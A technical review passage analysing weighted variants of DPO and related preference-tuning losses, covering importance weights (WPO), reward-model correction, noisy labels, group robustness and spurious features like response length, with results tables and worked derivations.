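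The other change, which they call alignment, deals with differences in the model's confidence. Suppose that at every step of one answer the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and at every step of another it chooses between two with 90% and 10%. Long responses that the model itself writes would get weights of about 0.36 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, although both are perfectly on-policy. To even this out, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by a reference value. Greedy alignment uses the probability of the likeliest token, which gives 0.71 and 0.80 in this example. Sampled alignment, the default, uses the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the expected probability of a randomly sampled token. It gives 0.94 and 0.88. (The example is a calculation made here.)

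### Results over five seeds

Zhou and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B for one epoch and Llama 3 8B Instruct for two, with five random seeds per setting. They used the same learning rate and $\beta$ (0.01) for DPO and WPO. The off-policy data were about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For the hybrid data, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and scored them all. The chosen response had to score 5 or 6, and the rejected one was a random response that scored at least a point lower.

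| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, off-policy | 20.6% | 24.4% | 7.36 | 7.37 |
| Llama 3, off-policy | 28.2% | 33.8% | 8.10 | 8.14 |
| Mistral, hybrid | 37.9% | 42.0% | 7.14 | 7.38 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 44.2% | 45.8% | 8.16 | 8.18 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-turbo. Based on the reported spread over seeds, three of the four gains are more than four standard errors, and the gain for Llama 3 on hybrid data is about two. Scores barely change on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's score for identical answers can vary by 0.1, so the benchmark couldn't detect most of these differences. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, WPO won 55–60% of the time.

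Win rates measure only which answers a judge prefers. Zhou and colleagues also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and WPO's average score was 0.2 to 1.4 points below DPO's in all four settings. The largest change was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where Llama 3 scored 75.8% before tuning, 75.1% after DPO on hybrid data and 66.7% after WPO. WPO also scored lower in every setting on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary across seeds, but an 8-point drop in math suggests that the weights changed more than the style of the answers.

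Over five epochs of training on Mistral, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's held steady. DPO's best epoch was still worse than WPO's, so a better stopping point for DPO would not have closed the gap, though a different learning rate might have.

WPO's weights also raised the win rate of IPO on Mistral, from 25.0% to 29.4%. In the linear theory, the weights should have no effect if a run reaches IPO's target margin on every pair. But with $\beta = 0.01$ that target is a log-probability ratio of 50, which a single epoch may well not reach. The gains that Zhou and colleagues report for SimPO and KTO are harder to interpret because the unweighted models were public checkpoints trained by other researchers. Their highest win rate, 76.7% with a Gemma 2 model, has no unweighted run to compare it with.

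### Does distribution shift explain the gain?

If WPO works by correcting for off-policy responses, it should help less on hybrid data, where the model wrote many of the responses itself. For Llama 3 it did, with a gain of 1.6 points on hybrid data and 5.6 on off-policy data. But for Mistral the gain was slightly larger on hybrid data (4.1 points) than on off-policy data (3.8), which doesn't fit this explanation.

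The explanation still seems doubtful even though Mistral is the weaker model. GPT-4-turbo's responses probably won more often against Mistral's, which would leave more off-policy text among the chosen responses, but another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggests that the chosen responses matter less. They trained versions of WPO that used only one response's probability as the weight. The version that used the rejected response did about as well as full WPO, while the version that used the chosen response did worse than WPO and in most settings worse than DPO. In the hybrid data, Mistral wrote five of the six candidates, and GPT-4-turbo's would seldom have been the worse response in a pair, so most rejected responses were probably Mistral's own. The responses that seem to matter most were therefore probably already on-policy, and the gain still didn't shrink.

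The hybrid data also had different prompts, higher-quality chosen responses and a different annotator, so comparing gains between the datasets is not a clean test. Zhou and colleagues also tuned with WPO on responses that all came from the model. Comparing WPO with DPO on such data would be more informative, because the weights should have almost nothing to correct.

The one-sided versions of WPO differ from the full method in another way. Full WPO is symmetric in the two responses, but a weight based only on the rejected response is label-dependent. By Qu and colleagues' formula, it shifts the learned preference toward whichever response the model currently finds less likely. The version based on the chosen response shifts it the other way, toward the model's existing habits. This could explain why the two did so differently even if distribution shift had nothing to do with it. (This is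 a derivation, not a published result.)

### The missing denominator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO's weights aren't importance weights. An importance weight is a ratio. To estimate the loss on responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ using responses from another policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$, each pair needs the weight

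$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

WPO uses only the numerator of the importance weight. That would be correct only if the model that wrote the data gave every possible response the same probability, and no language model does.

Suppose the model that wrote the data gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and so does the model being tuned. There is no mismatch, and the ratio is 1 for both answers. Weighting each answer by its probability would still raise A's share of the total from 80% to 94%, because A gets credit once for being common in the data and again for being likely under the policy. (The example is ours, though the objection is theirs.)

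Zhou and colleagues avoid this double counting in their derivation by treating the dataset as a fixed list in which each labelled pair appears once. The product of probabilities then gives the right mix of the listed pairs. But a common kind of answer will appear on the list in many slightly different wordings, so the double counting returns.

Developers often can't compute the denominator. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, some of them closed, and a developer can't look up how likely GPT-4 was to write a given sentence. Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO's weights may be reasonable in that case. In their own experiments, the starting model wrote all the responses, so the denominator was available.

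### Correcting a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply the full ratio to the older two-step method, which trains a reward model on pairs from the starting policy and then tunes the policy with reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores keep rising while response quality stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift combined with misspecification, the case in which Shimodaira showed that importance weights are worthwhile.

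The method alternates between tuning the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model on the original labelled pairs, weighted to reflect the new policy. At each switch, it also resets parts of the optimizer and moves the reference point of the distance penalty to the latest policy. In a small test with two-dimensional actions instead of text and a deliberately tiny reward model, unmodified ratios worked well, and the policy came close to the best possible one after three rounds.

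The language-model experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat answers. A large public reward model labeled the pairs and scored the results in place of human judges. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with three rounds of the corrected method. The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from single runs.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected reward model |
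|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

In Ackermann and colleagues' table, WPO did better than DPO in three settings and worse in three, with an average difference of 0.1 points, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. They used WPO without alignment, which may have reduced its benefit. The result also fits the distribution-shift explanation, since the tuned model started out as the one that wrote the data.

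The corrected reward model did better than standard reinforcement learning in every setting, but the weights may have contributed little to the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues used a form of the ratio that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001 because raw ratios for whole responses vary enormously. Since $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, no pair's weight could exceed about 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely under the new policy would still get a weight of about 0.95 (calculated here).

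Their ablation, which used one seed on the summarization task, supports the same conclusion. Standard reinforcement learning reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the distance penalty, with the original reward model and no weights, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Larger exponents make the weights less equal, but win rates showed no trend across exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, ranging from 70.0% to 74.3%. The experiments didn't include an exponent of zero, which would have retrained the reward model with equal weights and shown directly whether the weights contributed anything.

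### Weights that switch pairs off

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) weights each preference pair's DPO loss by the product of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the two responses, up to a cap. Apart from the cap, this is a correct importance weight if the reference policy generated the responses, but other models generated those in UltraFeedback, one of the paper's datasets.

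Their argument concerns how DPO keeps the policy near its reference. Let $\rho$ be a pair's log-probability ratio relative to the reference policy, so that the margin is $\beta\rho$. For small $\rho$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2 .$$

The second term increases the preference for the chosen response, and the third penalizes distance from the reference. When averaged over responses from the current policy, the third term's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, the usual distance penalty. This is no longer true when the average is over old responses and the policy has since changed. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients could point in opposing directions when $\beta$ was small, and that importance weights realigned them.

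The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B with three seeds. In a summarization task with $\beta = 0.01$, DPO reached its best win rate after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version didn't decline and stayed much closer to the reference policy. On HH-RLHF, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, weighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 81.8% to 84.6% with a reward model. After tuning on UltraFeedback, the weighted model had a win rate of 6.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.8% without weighting, and scored 5.44 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.39.

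All the weights equal 1 at the start, because the policy is a copy of its reference. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the ratios fell as training went on, and they compare the effect to early stopping. The drop can be abrupt. If DPO lowers the log-probability of a chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 8, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the margin is only 0.3 and DPO's built-in factor is still 0.43. But the weight drops to $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If the chosen response had instead gained 3 and the rejected one lost 3, the margin would be the same and the weight would still be 1.

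The theorems showing that the effect of weights fades with training don't apply here because some weights approach zero, so longer training may not erase the effect. But the learning rates of the weighted and unweighted runs are no longer comparable, since the same settings give the weighted run smaller and smaller gradients. Adam partly compensates for this, and its steps then depend mostly on the few pairs that still have substantial weight. Nguyen and colleagues plot win rates against distance from the reference policy, which is fairer than comparing runs at the same step, but they don't compare their method with DPO using a learning rate that decreases to match the shrinking gradients.

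WPO similarly lowers a pair's weight as training makes the rejected response less likely, but more gradually because of length normalization. This drop in weight may be why WPO held up better than DPO over five epochs.

### A test on speech models

Text-to-speech offers more direct measures of behavior than a judge's preferences. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech* compares DPO and WPO on CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, two models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were expert speech, either real recordings or the output of a stronger model, and the rejected ones came from the model being tuned. DPO and WPO both used two epochs, the same learning rate and $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows word error rates, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, so lower is better.

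| Model and expert | LibriTTS: start | DPO | WPO | SEED: start | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, real | 3.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-SoVITS, real | 9.5% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

WPO had the lower error rate in three of the eight comparisons and DPO in the other five. Most differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. Changing the expert that supplied the chosen responses mattered more than adding the weights. Both losses made CosyVoice harder to understand when the chosen responses were real recordings and easier to understand when they were synthetic speech. Every chosen response came from another speaker or model, which is the kind of mismatch WPO is meant to correct. But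 the rejected responses were the model's own, so the lack of a consistent gain fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the rejected responses matter most.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 damaged both CosyVoice models. On LibriTTS the error rate rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. The log-probability of the starting model's speech fell by 22.3 per token with DPO and 8.4 with WPO. A drop of 8.4 per token multiplies WPO's unaligned weight by about 0.0002, so many pairs probably had almost no effect on training by then, but the model was already damaged. The study warns that two losses with the same $\beta$ don't necessarily produce equally strong updates.

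Every loss in this comparison, including the "unweighted" DPO loss, had an extra weight given by the fixed formula $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ measures how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one and is at most 1. The WPO runs therefore had two sets of weights and the DPO runs had one. A separate experiment compared the formula with constant weights. With DPO, the error rate was 4.1% with constant weights and 4.3% with the formula, and speaker similarity and predicted sound quality were also slightly better with constant weights.

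WPO, whose weights change with the current policy, gave similar results to DPO in two-phase training. In the first phase, the chosen responses began with synthetic expert speech and ended with CosyVoice's own continuation. This lowered the error rate from 3.9% to 3.2% with DPO and 3.3% with WPO. The second phase used the expert's complete synthetic speech and newly generated rejected responses, and the error rate rose to 4.2% with DPO and 4.3% with WPO, both above the starting rate.

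### Better data or better tuning?

The quality of the responses can matter more than the details of the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the tuned model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This need not conflict with WPO's result that the rejected side explains most of the gain, because that result concerns whether the model would have written the rejected response, which is separate from how good the response is.

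A theorem from the same study helps to separate the two. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO's best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives a helpful answer half the time and an evasive one half the time, while 90% of the chosen responses are helpful. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the tuned model is helpful 90% of the time. If they come from another model that is also helpful 90% of the time, the chosen and rejected distributions cancel, and the tuned model stays at 50%. Training doesn't make it less evasive because few of the rejected responses are evasive.

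Weighting by the rejected response alone, with the correct ratio, would restore the 90%. Weighting by both responses would leave the policy at 50%, because the invariance result covers symmetric weights. WPO's weights are symmetric, as are those of Ackermann and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues. In this idealized setting, then, none of them changes the best policy, and any benefit has to come from limited models, finite data or training that stops early. (The example and its extension to weights are derivations made here.)

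Weights based on the policy's probabilities may also happen to correlate with data quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets violate reward coherence, a check on whether labels agree with reward scores. If the policy assigns lower probability to the text in such pairs, WPO would give them less weight, and this partial filtering of bad labels would improve the results even without a mismatch between policies.

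WPO's gains could also come from hyperparameter tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight preference losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and no method clearly beat DPO. The remaining difference was between losses that compare two responses directly and losses that score each response separately. WPO wasn't among the eight, so the study doesn't refute its gains. But in Zhou and colleagues' results for Mistral, switching from DPO to unweighted IPO raised the win rate by 4.4 points, slightly more than adding weights to DPO did. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw differences of that size between losses shrink after tuning.

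### What a fair comparison would need

The four comparisons of weighted and unweighted losses above all used the same $\beta$ and the same amount of training for both. None reports a learning rate tuned separately for each loss, and none reports an effective sample size. These omissions matter more for some methods than for others. If WPO's pair weights were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the effective sample size would be 96% of the dataset, or about 61,000 of 63,000 pairs. If the logarithms of Nguyen and colleagues' weights followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, it would be about 2% without the cap. A batch of 64 pairs would then carry little more information than a single pair. (Both figures are calculations made here.)

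Rescaling the weights in each batch to an average of 1 would stop them from acting as a hidden change in the learning rate. It would also remove most of the braking effect, so researchers should test the weighted loss with and without rescaling. If the benefit disappears with rescaling, a developer could probably get it more simply by lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalizes long answers. Its win rate was 83.9% when judged by their reward model, compared with 81.8% for plain DPO, but 58.0% when judged by GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. A gain of three points from a single judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better, though it can still show that the model has changed. Task scores such as GSM8K accuracy and word error rates are easier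 to interpret.

Researchers could test the distribution-shift explanation by shuffling the weights among the pairs in each batch. Shuffling would preserve the average weight and the effective sample size. If the weights shrink over time, the shuffled weights would also slow training about as much as the original ones. Shuffling would remove only the link between a pair's weight and its likelihood under the policy. If most of the gain survived, correcting for off-policy data couldn't be the reason for it.

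## Do weights help with unreliable labels, minority groups and misleading features?

Unlike WPO's weights, weights meant to correct wrong labels, protect a minority group or remove a misleading feature usually depend on the label or on who gave it. Such weights can have a lasting effect, though it may not be the intended one.

### Why wrong labels change the ideal solution

Suppose 80% of careful judges prefer response $a$ to response $b$, but random errors flip 30% of the labels. Only 62% of the recorded labels favor $a$, and DPO learns a 62% preference however much data it gets. If a developer could identify the flipped labels and halve their weight, the learned preference would rise to 69%. Giving them zero weight would restore it to 80%. These figures were calculated for this report. Because the weights depend on the label, they change the ideal margin by the odds formula.

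Developers don't know which labels are wrong, so most methods use the margin to guess. A label is suspect if the policy has learned from other pairs to favor the rejected response. But DPO's built-in factor gives those pairs the most weight, which *ROPO* (2024) warns may amplify the impact of noise.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average loss with

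$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

Differentiating this gives the ordinary DPO gradient with weights proportional to $\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}$. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair with a margin of −3 gets a weight proportional to 0.05, and one with a margin of 3 gets a weight proportional to 0.95. After multiplication by DPO's own factor, pairs with margins near zero have the most influence, and those with large positive or negative margins have little.

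These weights also change the ideal solution. If $\beta' > 1$, Dr. DPO raises the odds in the labels to the power $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$, so $\beta' = 2$ squares them. In the example above, the learned preference goes from 62% to 73%, closer to the true 80%. But if none of the labels were wrong, the same setting would turn a genuine 80% preference into 94%. With $\beta' \le 1$ the ideal policy always sides with the majority. (Both the weights and the power are derivations, not published results.)

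Wu and colleagues found that swapping labels at random slowed DPO and worsened its results, and that lowering $\beta$ didn't repair the damage when 40% were swapped. They report that Dr. DPO improved results with and without added noise. Its results were less favorable in a later paper, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for one epoch on UltraFeedback without added noise. Dr. DPO's win rate against plain DPO averaged 49.8% across the three models and seven benchmarks, and was above 50% in 10 of the 21 combinations.

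### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded label points the same way as the true preference. The loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\big[\,w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big].$$

With $w_i = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, with $w_i = \tfrac12$ the pair has no effect, and with $w_i = 0$ the label is reversed.

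Because $w_i$ sits inside the logarithm, it isn't a per-example weight in the usual sense. Its effect on the gradient is the same as multiplying the DPO loss by

$$\frac{(2w_i-1)\,\sigma(m_i)}{w_i\,\sigma(m_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)},$$

which is negative when $w_i < \tfrac12$. A $w_i$ of 0.66 cuts a pair's push to about a third when the margin is near zero and to a tenth when the margin is −2. The position inside the logarithm also affects the ideal solution. Setting $w_i = 0.7$ for every pair in the earlier example gives exactly the true 80% preference, whereas multiplying every pair's loss by 0.7 would leave it at 62%. (The multiplier and these figures are again derived here.)

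Training starts with ordinary DPO and $w_i = 1$ for all pairs. Luo and colleagues then divide each margin by a robust measure of how much the margins vary, which gives $z_i$. Pairs with $z_i$ above a cutoff $-c$ keep $w_i = 1$ exactly. For the others, the first update is

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda\,(1+a_i)}{2a_i\,(1+\lambda)}, \qquad a_i = |\tanh(z_i/2)|, \quad \lambda = e^c - 1.$$

With $c = 0.85$, the value used for the language model, a pair at $z_i = -2$ gets a weight of 0.66. The policy then trains with these weights, and the cycle repeats. Under some settings, $w_i$ can fall to zero over several rounds. In the language-model runs it stayed above one half, so suspect pairs lost influence but no label was reversed.

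The experiment used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds. The table shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, as judged by a reward model.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, true flip rate given | not applicable | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
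| Loss corrected for the true flip rate | not applicable | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO combines the ordinary loss, a loss for the reversed label, and a loss that pulls the margin toward zero. Each pair's margin determines how much each loss contributes.

Neither method's win rate fell as the labels got worse, but finding the wrong labels can explain only part of that. Luo and colleagues' method flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. With 20% of labels flipped, deleting every flagged pair would remove about 16% of the data but lower the share of flipped labels only to about 17%. A rough calculation for this report, based on the table, suggests that plain DPO would then score about 43%, not 54%. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though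 it corrected flipped pairs no more often than it would have by choosing pairs at random.

Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. UltraFeedback already contains some labeling errors, which may explain part of this gain. The methods may also help by limiting the influence of pairs with very negative margins, whether or not their labels are wrong. Label smoothing, a form of regularization, did worse than plain DPO, so regularization in general isn't enough to explain the gain.

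A single label carries little information about its own reliability. Luo and colleagues prove that when flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best possible test misclassifies a share $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of labels even if the true rewards are known, where $d$ is the difference in reward. That is 12% for a difference of 2 and 38% for a difference of 0.5. Finding every flipped label among 20,000 pairs would require every difference to be about 10 or more. Flipped labels also become harder to identify from the policy as noise increases. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, the share of Luo and colleagues' correction that fell on flipped labels dropped from 2.6 to 1.7 times the share expected by chance. Qu and colleagues saw the same trend in learned weights.

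Whether the effect lasts depends on what the policy learns first. With $w_i$ above one half, the loss still falls as the margin grows, so a flexible model could eventually memorize a wrong label. That pair's margin would then be positive, and the next update would give it full weight again. But a pair's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin becomes more negative, so a policy that has first learned the general pattern may never memorize the exceptions in a run of realistic length (a derivation). Luo and colleagues' proofs that the method recovers the right preferences cover linear models, not the settings of their language-model runs.

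*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens. This differs from per-example weighting because it changes how a pair's margin is computed rather than how much the pair counts.

### Rare groups and groups that disagree

A preference-tuned model can serve a group badly because the group is rare in the data or because it disagrees with other groups. If speakers of one language supply 2% of the pairs but want the same kind of answers as everyone else, extra weight on their pairs makes the model learn from their prompts sooner, and in the ideal case no other group has to lose by it. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, and the prompt doesn't show who is asking, no policy can satisfy both, so the weights determine the compromise. Adding the group's name to the prompt removes this conflict, since the model can then learn a different answer for each group.

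Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do add the group's name. They apply the idea behind group DRO to preference tuning by minimizing the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. Let $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs come from group $g$, and let $\alpha_g$ be the group's weight. At each step they draw a pair, update the weight of its group by

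$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta_\alpha\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\eta_\alpha$ a step size, and rescale all the group weights to sum to one. They then multiply the pair's gradient by $N\alpha_g/N_g$. Dividing by $N_g$ compensates for the size of the group, and $\alpha_g$ grows for groups whose losses have been high so far. If two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.7 and 0.5, then with $\eta_\alpha = 0.01$ the weights are about 73% and 27% after 500 steps (calculated here).

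In simulations with 300 pairs and two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size. The fixed weights came closest to the adaptive ones when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights were all equal and so couldn't help, but the adaptive method still lowered the worst group's loss.

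They also tuned Gemma 2B, an open language model, on answers to opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. The more popular answer was the chosen response and a random other answer the rejected one. Averaged over five seeds, the adaptive version of IPO gave the worst-off group a lower test loss and higher accuracy than plain IPO did, and narrowed the gap between groups. The weights rose for two groups on which the model had done badly before preference tuning. If the paper's group numbers follow its list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The method therefore seems to have helped groups that were hard for the model rather than rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues say it offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard.

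Theory gives little reason to expect this improvement to survive long training. For a linear policy and fixed group weights, Ramesh and colleagues derive IPO's solution as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W\,\mathbf 1,$$

where each row of $S$ holds the feature difference of one pair, $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the weights $\alpha_g/N_g$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The inverse exists only if there are at least as many pairs as parameters. With more parameters than pairs, $W$ usually drops out after long training, as in the earlier results on squared loss. Gemma 2B has about 2 billion parameters and the survey data about 2,500 examples, so the gain probably depends on the run ending before IPO reaches its targets.

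If the prompt doesn't reveal the group, minimizing the worst group's loss has an odd result. Take a single pair of responses on which two groups disagree. At a margin of zero, each group's DPO loss is $\log 2$, and moving the margin in either direction raises the loss of one of them. The best margin is therefore exactly zero, whatever the sizes of the groups and however strong their preferences, so tuning leaves the reference policy's preference between the two responses unchanged. (This, too, is a derivation.)

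*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has the related aim of protecting against a change in whose preferences matter, but it optimizes over a range of possible preference models. It doesn't replicate Ramesh and colleagues' result, which comes from one small model and one dataset.

Methods for noisy labels lower the weight of examples with a high loss, as Dr. DPO does with pairs, while methods for minorities raise it, as group robust optimization does with groups. A developer therefore has to know why the loss is high before choosing a weight, but without group names, a minority's labels look just like errors. If 20% of users consistently want the other answer, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$ treats them as a 6% minority. If random errors flip 30% of one group's labels, that group's average loss can't fall below about 0.61 unless the model memorizes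 the errors, and group robust training may keep shifting weight toward it. (The 6% and 0.61 figures are calculated here.)

### Misleading features

A response's length, formatting and agreement with the user can predict whether judges prefer it without making it better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained with DPO can learn to favor such features even if every label is right and the data are unlimited.

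They study a policy that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, some of which determine a response's true value while others, called spurious, only correlate with it. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, $\mu$ its average, and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. While margins are small, training settles at a parameter change $\tilde\theta$ with

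$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu .$$

A spurious feature such as length can get a nonzero weight in two ways. If chosen responses are longer on average, length directly predicts the label. If differences in length correlate with differences in quality, some of the weight that should go to quality goes to length, even when chosen responses aren't longer on average.

For example, let the chosen response always be better, by 1 or 3 units of quality equally often. In 80% of pairs it is also one unit longer, and in the other 20% one unit shorter, regardless of the gap in quality. Solving the equation shows that the policy values a unit of length as much as 0.47 units of quality. Length is useful to the fit because it raises the margin on most pairs with a small quality gap. (The example is ours.)

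Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each tie gets a random label, so on average the labels favor neither response, and the loss is lowest when the policy is indifferent between them. In the example, the weight on length falls from 0.47 to 0.31 if ties that differ by one unit of length make up 25% of the training data, and to 0.18 if they make up 50%. The weight on quality rises slightly.

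They tested this with Llama 3.2 1B, which had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, while building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The table shows accuracy when that correlation stays, disappears or reverses. Informative ties differ strongly in the irrelevant details, and the other ties differ little. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

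| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but that probably isn't why they did better. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties as a quarter of the data, it reached about 70%. Both tasks are synthetic, though, and in real preference data it is much harder to tell which responses are equally good.

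A tie's effect on the policy is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its current margin, so a tie teaches the policy nothing if the policy is already indifferent about it. In the follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore picked the ties with the largest absolute margins. On a version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where safe responses usually contained more emojis, selected ties gave 68.4% and random ones 59.3%.

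Ties should have a lasting effect if each one appears with both labels, because the target margin then stays at zero. Giving each tie one random label has the same effect on average early in training, but a large model could eventually memorize those labels (derived here).

### Could weights replace the ties?

Weights can have the same effect when enough pairs separate the two features. In the length example, if pairs with a shorter chosen response get four times the weight of the others, length no longer predicts the label. The policy then learns no preference for length, a better result than with 50% ties. These weights depend on the label.

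Balancing with weights shrinks the effective sample size, and the loss grows quickly as informative pairs become rarer. Balancing an 80:20 split leaves 64% of the original sample size, while balancing a 99:1 split leaves 4%, or about 2,400 of 60,000 pairs. In a linear model, long training on the four kinds of pairs in the example would remove the preference for length even without example weights, because the maximum-margin solution gives length a coefficient of zero. The example weights still matter because few runs last that long.

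If no pair separates the features, weights can't help. Suppose the chosen response is always better and longer by the same number of units. Every gradient then raises the value of quality and length equally, so a linear policy that starts out neutral will always value them equally, whatever the weights. A tie provides the missing information because its responses differ in length but not in quality. There is also a less extreme case, in which the chosen response is always longer but not by a fixed proportion. Weights can then change how much the policy learns about length relative to quality, but early in training any positive weights still make it value length more. (The results in this subsection so far are derivations made here.)

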